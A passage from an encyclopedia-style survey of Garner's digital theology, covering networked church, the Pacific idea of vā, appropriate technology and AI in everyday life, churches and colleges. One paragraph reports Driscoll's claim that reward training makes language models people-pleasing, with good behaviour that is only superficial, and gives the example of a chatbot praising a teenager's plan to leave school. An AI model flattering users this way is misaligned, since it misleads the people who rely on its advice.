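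He had taken up a related subject in "Imaging Christ in Digital Worlds" (2019), which deals with continuity and discontinuity in discipleship, the practice of following Jesus. It appeared in *Social Media and Faith Formation*, a collection of three articles by Soukup, da Silva and Garner. Da Silva's article is about a change in religious teaching "from transmission to sharing". This change fits the picture of authority in *Networked Theology*, since teachers have less control over doctrine when they share it in posts that people can reply to.

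Garner's 2020 chapter on the ethics of social media, "Duties, Consequences or Virtues?", is named after the three main approaches in moral philosophy. For example, a woman deciding whether to share an unconfirmed rumour about a local politician might consider her duty not to bear false witness, the damage if the rumour is false, or the sort of person she becomes by passing on gossip. Weighing consequences is unusually difficult on social media because she cannot know how far the post will spread. *Networked Theology* had favoured the language of virtue, and Ward lists humility, honesty and authenticity among the qualities it recommends.

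### Churches in the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic forced churches to answer these questions quickly. In 2020 Campbell gathered reflections from thirty researchers and pastors in an e-book, *The Distanced Church*. Garner contributed a short essay on pragmatism, creativity and "rhythms of life". In 2021 he wrote another for a sequel, on the move from distanced church to returning church and then to hybrid church, which meets both online and in person.

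Many of the pastors saw a profound opportunity in the crisis, according to the *Overview Report of Key Findings From The Distanced Church*. But they had to organise online meetings quickly, and a church in lockdown could not spend months on careful communal discernment about whether to stream its services. It could use the method afterwards, when deciding whether to keep the stream. By then the justice question had become more complicated. Ending the stream might exclude a housebound member who had been able to attend every week for the first time in years, while keeping it might encourage healthy members to stay at home.

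### Digital theology as a field

By 2020 Garner was placing this work in a field called digital theology. His article "Digital Theology: A Proposal and the Need for Diverse Voices" appeared that November in *Cursor_*, a free online theology journal that publishes experimental formats alongside peer-reviewed research. He had given a paper with a similar title in San Diego a year earlier.

In a note to "Eschatological Companions", Garner defines digital theology as work that treats digital culture as "the context in which theology is done". He distinguishes it from digital religion, the more sociological field for which Campbell is known. Digital theologians, he writes, seek a dialogue in which theology and digital culture affect each other, and emphasise God's relationship with the world.

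Online Communion shows how digital theology differs from the sociology of digital religion. A sociologist might ask people who took bread and wine at home in front of a laptop whether they felt part of a congregation. A digital theologian would also ask whether this was really Communion, and whether the experience should change what the church teaches about it. The theologian's answer persuades mainly people who share some of her beliefs, while the sociologist's findings can persuade people of any religion or none. But a minister deciding whether to hold the service again needs both.

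In practice the two fields overlap. Kurlberg, in *Digital Theology*, notes a strong affinity between them and says that digital theologians also borrow from media studies and computer science. *Networked Theology* belongs to both fields, with Campbell's sociology in the chapter on networked religion and theology in the chapter on the neighbour.

The second half of the article's title raises the question of who takes part, and Garner's later work suggests that he is especially concerned about scholars outside Europe and North America. In 2024 he gave a paper on "just how global" the global digital theology community is, and it became the opening chapter of a book edited by Höhne and Mannerfelt. Robinson, in *Digital-Interkulturelle Theologie* (2026), calls Garner one of the best-known figures in the field and credits him with helping bring together an international group of researchers.

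Robinson also explains why so many people are missing. A small share of the world's Christian groups, in western Europe and around the North Atlantic, has long dominated academic theology. Most Christians cannot afford the books, conferences and university fees, and western scholars have often dismissed what other churches produce as religious communication rather than theology. Robinson would count any deliberate and lasting expression of a group's Christian self-understanding as theology, including what it publishes online. Free journals and online meetings reduce the cost, but they do less to overcome the language barrier, since even the free journals based in Africa and Asia that he recommends publish in English.

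### The digital vā

Garner's next article for *Cursor_*, "The Digital Vā: Teu Le Vā in Online Spaces" (2021), written with Terry Pouono, drew on the Pacific idea of *vā*, a Samoan word for the space between people or things. The Samoan writer Albert Wendt, quoted by Lopesi, Engels-Schwarzpaul and colleagues in *Tōmua Introduction*, explains that it is "not space that separates but space that relates". *Teu le vā* means to care for that space, and so for the relationship. Wendt says this is crucial in cultures that understand a person in terms of the group.

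The idea suits online life because the vā persists across distance. Suppose relatives in Auckland, Sydney and Apia share a group chat, and a nephew posts a joke that embarrasses his aunt. Much online ethics would focus on the two of them, and on whether he broke a rule or she has a right to have the post removed. Someone who thinks in terms of the vā would also ask what the joke has done to the relationships among everyone in the chat, and who should help repair them, since deleting the post would not be enough.

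The vā also describes the quality of a relationship, which the network image leaves out because a link is either there or not. Two people who despise each other can remain connected for years while the vā between them is in a bad state, and both have a responsibility to look after it.

There is evidence that people already use the idea in this way. In *Negotiating the Digital Vā* (2021), Thomsen, Lopesi and colleagues used *talanoa*, a Pacific form of open conversation that also serves as a research method, to study how early-career Pacific scholars used Twitter. They found that the scholars formed relationships there and cared for the vā between them despite living in different countries. However, these scholars had a Pacific heritage in common, so the study does not show that strangers without a shared heritage could do the same.

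Robinson reports that teu le vā is now one of several non-western approaches prominent in the online material of the Global Network for Digital Theology. He cites Garner and Pouono in a discussion of decolonial computing, where scholars have focused more on the ethics of digital technology and on relations between researchers and the people they study than on computational methods. A researcher who took teu le vā seriously would have to build a relationship with any Samoan congregation whose posts she analysed, and maintain it after publishing.

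## His work on artificial intelligence

Garner's recent work is about how people should live with artificial intelligence (AI) that is already in use. He draws on an idea from his 2019 paper "Co-Creating as Appropriate Technology", published in *Thought Matters*, a Salvation Army theology journal. The title combines the created co-creator, the central image of his thesis, with "appropriate technology", a term from development economics.

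### Appropriate technology

The economist E. F. Schumacher did the most to popularise the idea of appropriate technology, in *Small Is Beautiful* (1973). Rich countries were sending poor ones large machines that few people there could afford or mend. Schumacher wanted tools that almost anyone could buy, that worked on a small scale and that left room for the user's creativity. An appropriate technology suits the people, community and purposes it serves. A village with no mechanic may be better off with a hand pump than a diesel one, even though the diesel pump raises more water.

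Christians also took up the idea. *Appropriate Technology for the Third World*, a 1985 Christian article, uses an ecological centre named after Albert Schweitzer as its example. *Appropriate Technology and the “Harmony Way” in Frontier Missions*, from the mission organisation Frontier Ventures, criticises the assumptions that newer is better and that scale equals success. It prefers platforms that "distribute power rather than concentrate it".

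The idea helps people choose what to make, a question Hefner's image leaves open, because anyone who asks whether a technology is appropriate has to consider who will use it and for what. Garner returned to the term in his 2024 keynote for ISCAST. In the abstract, he names it alongside "biblical and theological insights" as a way to help identify the basis of wise living, but he does not define it or list criteria. The term's ordinary meaning is enough to apply it to an everyday use of AI, such as drafting a sermon, though this example is not Garner's.

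Suppose a minister has two funerals in one week and asks a chatbot to write Sunday's sermon. The draft is fluent and sound, but it doesn't take into account that the congregation has just buried two members. To fix that, the minister would have to type in private details about their families. If he used the chatbot to write his sermon every week, he would also lose the hours of reading that teach him to preach, and people who found out might feel deceived. The tool seems inappropriate for writing his sermons, though it could still help him shorten one that runs to forty minutes.

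A rural church might have no minister, only a farmer who has never studied theology and has until now led services by reading out old printed sermons. A chatbot could explain the Bible passage to her, and she could add what she knows about her neighbours. The same software may suit her church much better than the minister's, and a general rule for or against AI in preaching would not account for this difference.

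Frontier Ventures' concern about power counts against the chatbot in both churches. Neither congregation could inspect it, and the company that runs it could change how the chatbot explains the Bible without telling them.

### AI as an environment

A more serious difficulty is that the test assumes people can choose. A church can decline to use a chatbot, but its members cannot opt out of the software their bank uses to assess loans. Garner deals with AI of this kind in "Artificial Intelligence and Human Flourishing in the Everyday World", a paper he gave in Hong Kong on 30 March 2023. His abstract in the conference programme (Hong Kong Baptist University, 2023) outlines the argument. Checketts and Chan (2025) published the paper as a chapter of *Social and Ethical Considerations of AI in East Asia and Beyond*, and he may have revised the argument for it.

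Garner begins with the spread of AI from the laboratory into ordinary life, through facial recognition, language processing, autonomous transport and planning systems. People are often unaware of how much of it there is. He asks how they should live with it, and says that this question "pragmatically eclipses" the questions of whether AI could be conscious or have an immortal soul, and whether its companionship might diminish our humanity. He calls those questions important but does not try to answer them.

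This order makes sense for many purposes. A woman whose bank has refused her a loan needs to know how to appeal, whether or not the software is conscious. The order works less well for companionship. If a widower talks to a chatbot every evening, his daughter may reasonably want to know whether it cares about him. That is a question about what the machine is, and her answer will affect whether she feels relieved or worried. If some AI systems could suffer, how to treat them would also be an everyday question.

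Garner then argues that popular culture gives people the wrong picture of AI by presenting it as a separate thing, such as a humanoid robot or a digital assistant. He says it may have become an inseparable part of the environment in which "we live and breathe and have our being". The phrase echoes the Acts of the Apostles, where Paul tells the Athenians that people live and move and have their being in God. Garner does not comment on the echo, but Christian readers might take it as a warning about what they are coming to depend on.

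If AI is an environment, people must do more than use it wisely. Someone who lives beside a busy road can drive less, but she will still breathe the fumes until the rules change for everyone. Garner therefore asks both how to use AI wisely and what people must do "to promote human flourishing in an increasingly AI world". The second question goes further than the test of appropriate technology because it also applies to people who never chose the technology.

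He answers as a public theologian, drawing on Christianity and what he calls supplementary voices, and focuses on big data, surveillance and the workplace. He aims to be "robustly constructive", but the abstract contains no specific recommendations. Checketts and Chan placed the chapter in their book's section on Christian dialogues with culture, alongside a chapter on the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican initiative, and another comparing the Vatican with Silicon Valley.

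A warehouse example, again not Garner's own, shows how public theology might work in this setting. Suppose software records the seconds between each parcel a worker scans and warns her when she slows down. A Christian might object by citing the commandment to rest on the Sabbath, which covers servants and farm animals as well as the head of the household. Her colleagues could agree, without believing in God, that people should have some time when nobody is measuring them. The commandment also draws attention to the people with the least power to ask for a break. It does not settle how long the break should last, or whether the employer may measure anything at all.

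The theologian Brian Brock, who spoke in the same session, started from institutions, drawing on Shoshana Zuboff, who writes about companies that profit from collecting personal data, to argue that AI is rapidly changing the political and financial order of the West. He thought that even data privacy and legal contract no longer mean what they did, and he was especially concerned about health care. If Brock is right, choosing apps carefully does little to protect a patient. Garner's description of AI as an environment leads to a similar conclusion, but he writes less in his abstract about who built that environment and who profits from it.

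The conference itself focused mainly on immediate problems. The organisers wrote in Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ethical and Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that concerns such as algorithmic bias and excessive surveillance had "overtaken older predictions about AI uprising". Shortly before the conference opened, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to a report by AI and Faith, a network of religious and technical experts, the letter set the tone, but the general mood was guarded acceptance. The report's main lesson was that neither dreams nor panics about AI should distract people from the real problems around them.

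Garner puts the everyday effects of AI ahead of questions about whether machines resemble people. This does not amount to dismissing the danger of a catastrophe, since an AI system could do enormous damage without a soul or consciousness. A threat can also be real before it has hurt anyone, so the contrast between real problems and panics is too simple. Checketts and Chan include existential threats among the book's subjects in their *Introduction* (2025), but Garner does not mention them in his abstract. He also does not discuss regulation there, or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

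### What it is to be human

Garner gave more attention to human nature in his keynote, "Who Do You Say That I Am?", at a conference in Sydney that began on 29 November 2024. The title is a question Jesus asks his disciples in the gospels. As in his thesis, Garner expresses both wonder at human ingenuity and anxiety about what it produces. He groups AI and robotics with biotechnology, information technology and nanotechnology. He says these technologies raise existential questions and everyday worries, and also threaten the wellbeing of communities and the world.

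Garner's existential questions are about what it is to be human. The word "existential" could mislead readers who think of Bostrom's existential risks. Garner does mention threats to the world, which might include extinction, but he does not specify them.

He had made a related point earlier that year in "Faith and artificial intelligence", a talk whose abstract appears in Eva Burrows College's *Thought Matters Conference 2024*. Some people expect AI to harm individuals, communities and the planet, while others expect an age of health and plenty. Garner finds that all these reactions involve different ideas of what it means to be human. This is plausible for some disputes. Someone who thinks people need work to live well will be less pleased by the prospect of machines doing it all than someone who regards work as a burden. But two people with the same view of human nature can still disagree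 about AI because one of them thinks it will fail dangerously, and they can't use theology to settle which of them is right.

At the same event, David Wardle discussed AI as a threat to human uniqueness. Copernicus showed that our place in the universe is not special, Darwin did the same for our bodies, and some people now think AI has done the same for our minds. Wardle argues that humanity is still the bearer of God's image, because God became a weak, embodied human being and "not the 'Terminator'". Garner's 2005 view of dignity also protects human worth, since a machine that does someone's job better takes away none of the worth that comes from God, although this does not make up for the wages lost with the job.

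Stephen Driscoll, who works with Christian students in Canberra, took a darker approach in his Sydney talk on AI and the doctrine of sin. He wrote *Made in Our Image* (2024), a book on God and AI. (Google's Gemini model wrote the talk's summary in the programme, so the wording may not be his.) Driscoll compares the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with total depravity, the Protestant doctrine that sin affects every part of human nature. A model trained on vast amounts of internet text learns to imitate human vices. Developers then try to make it more civil through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for better answers. Driscoll likens this to people-pleasing and warns that it can produce superficial conformity that hides deeper moral problems.

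Driscoll and Garner would probably notice different things about the same conversation. Suppose a boy of sixteen tells a chatbot that he plans to leave school to sell trainers online, and it calls the plan brilliant. Driscoll's account helps explain the flattery, since a model rewarded for pleasing people will tend to praise them. Garner's concern with everyday life leads to questions about the boy, such as why he asked a chatbot and who else he could have talked to. Driscoll says more about how AI goes wrong, and alignment researchers share his worry about superficial good behaviour. The comparison with sin has limits, however, because sinners are answerable to God, and it is not clear that a language model, unlike the people who trained it, is answerable to anyone.

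Garner also discussed human nature in 2024 on the Australian radio programme *Soul Search*, presented by Meredith Lake. According to ISCAST's *Human Hope in the Age of AI*, the programme covered what makes a human being human, what people value and what a flourishing future would look like. The other guest was Juewei Shi, a Buddhist nun and scholar who, according to Nan Tien Institute, has a master's degree in computer science and engineering. In 2023 Garner recorded a podcast episode, "Understanding AI", with Richard Goodwin and Aaron Hodgson for the series *More Than Theology*.

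### AI in churches and colleges

In "Faith and artificial intelligence", Garner separates questions about worship and discipleship in the church from questions about how everyone in society can flourish in a world that AI is shaping. He bases both on the call to love God and one's neighbour, which he and Campbell had already used as a guide to digital media in *Networked Theology*.

Love of God and love of neighbour may lead to different conclusions. Suppose a new believer asks a chatbot how to pray because she is too embarrassed to ask her pastor. If it answers well, she may pray more, which seems consistent with love of God. But her pastor never learns that she is struggling, and nobody from the church will ring if she gives up. A church that cared about her as a neighbour would want her to have someone to talk to as well, and might start by asking why she was embarrassed.

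Arseny Ermakov, who spoke before Garner that evening, gave churches a reason not to treat technology as foreign to worship. Nearly half of the book of Exodus is about building the tabernacle, the Israelites' portable sanctuary, and God gives the craftspeople their skill. Ermakov concludes that Exodus presents worship as inherently technological. This is a good argument against banning screens or software from churches on principle, but a poor one for any particular device, since the Israelites also made a golden calf.

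Garner's June 2023 paper "Robot Discipling?" discussed what AI implies for Christian education, worship and spiritual life. It was for a conference on digital prophets, a category that included the technological dreamers of the digital age, according to the Global Network for Digital Theology's *Call for Papers* (2023). Garner has also recorded the videos *AI and Spiritual Life* and *What's next? Robot preachers and worship leaders?* for the Knox Centre, which trains Presbyterian ministers in New Zealand. At the Hong Kong conference, Junghyung Kim discussed robot priests and monks that had already appeared in Christian and Buddhist settings, and expected systems like ChatGPT to make them more versatile.

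Garner has spoken to several groups of educators about AI, according to his Eva Burrows College profile. In August 2023 he gave a webinar called "Wrestling with Artificial Intelligence" for New Zealand's independent tertiary colleges. He spoke to a society of Christian educators on AI, formation and ministry in May 2024, and to an international council for evangelical theological education on 28 July 2025.

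AI poses a particular difficulty for theological colleges because they train students' character as well as test their knowledge. A lecturer can use an oral exam instead of an essay to check whether a student understands the doctrine of the Trinity, but the exam will not replace the week of thought and prayer that she meant the essay to prompt and that he missed by using a chatbot.

### Partnership with God

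Garner returned to the idea of the created co-creator in his paper "Technology, Human Agency, and Partnership with God? Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Co-Creation", which was on the international network's programme in June 2025. Generative AI has made this subject harder than it was in 2007, because software can now produce the kinds of hymns and pictures that were once examples of human creativity.

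At the same conference, Mark Graves called generative AI "intrinsically creative" in *Theological Frontiers for AI Creativity* (2025). He argued that creativity involves novelty, value and surprise, and that AI's output regularly has all three. He used the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining old ideas, exploring an existing style and changing the style itself. He said AI excels at combining and also explores well, but that changing the style was still an aspiration.

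Even if Graves is right about creativity, AI is not necessarily a co-creator in Hefner's sense, because Hefner's co-creators are creatures who must answer for what they make. If a chatbot writes a hymn with a cruel verse about unbelievers, the congregation will rightly complain to the worship leader who chose it. She would still be responsible even if the AI were as inventive as any hymn writer.

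Garner's next paper for the network was on imagination, the arts and theology. According to GoNeDiGiTal's *Joint Program*, he and Miriam Fisher were due to present it on 15 June 2026 at a conference reviewing digital theology so far. The organisers paired the conference with a workshop on AI in the church, for which the University of Zurich's *Church and AI* invited studies of how churches actually use the technology.
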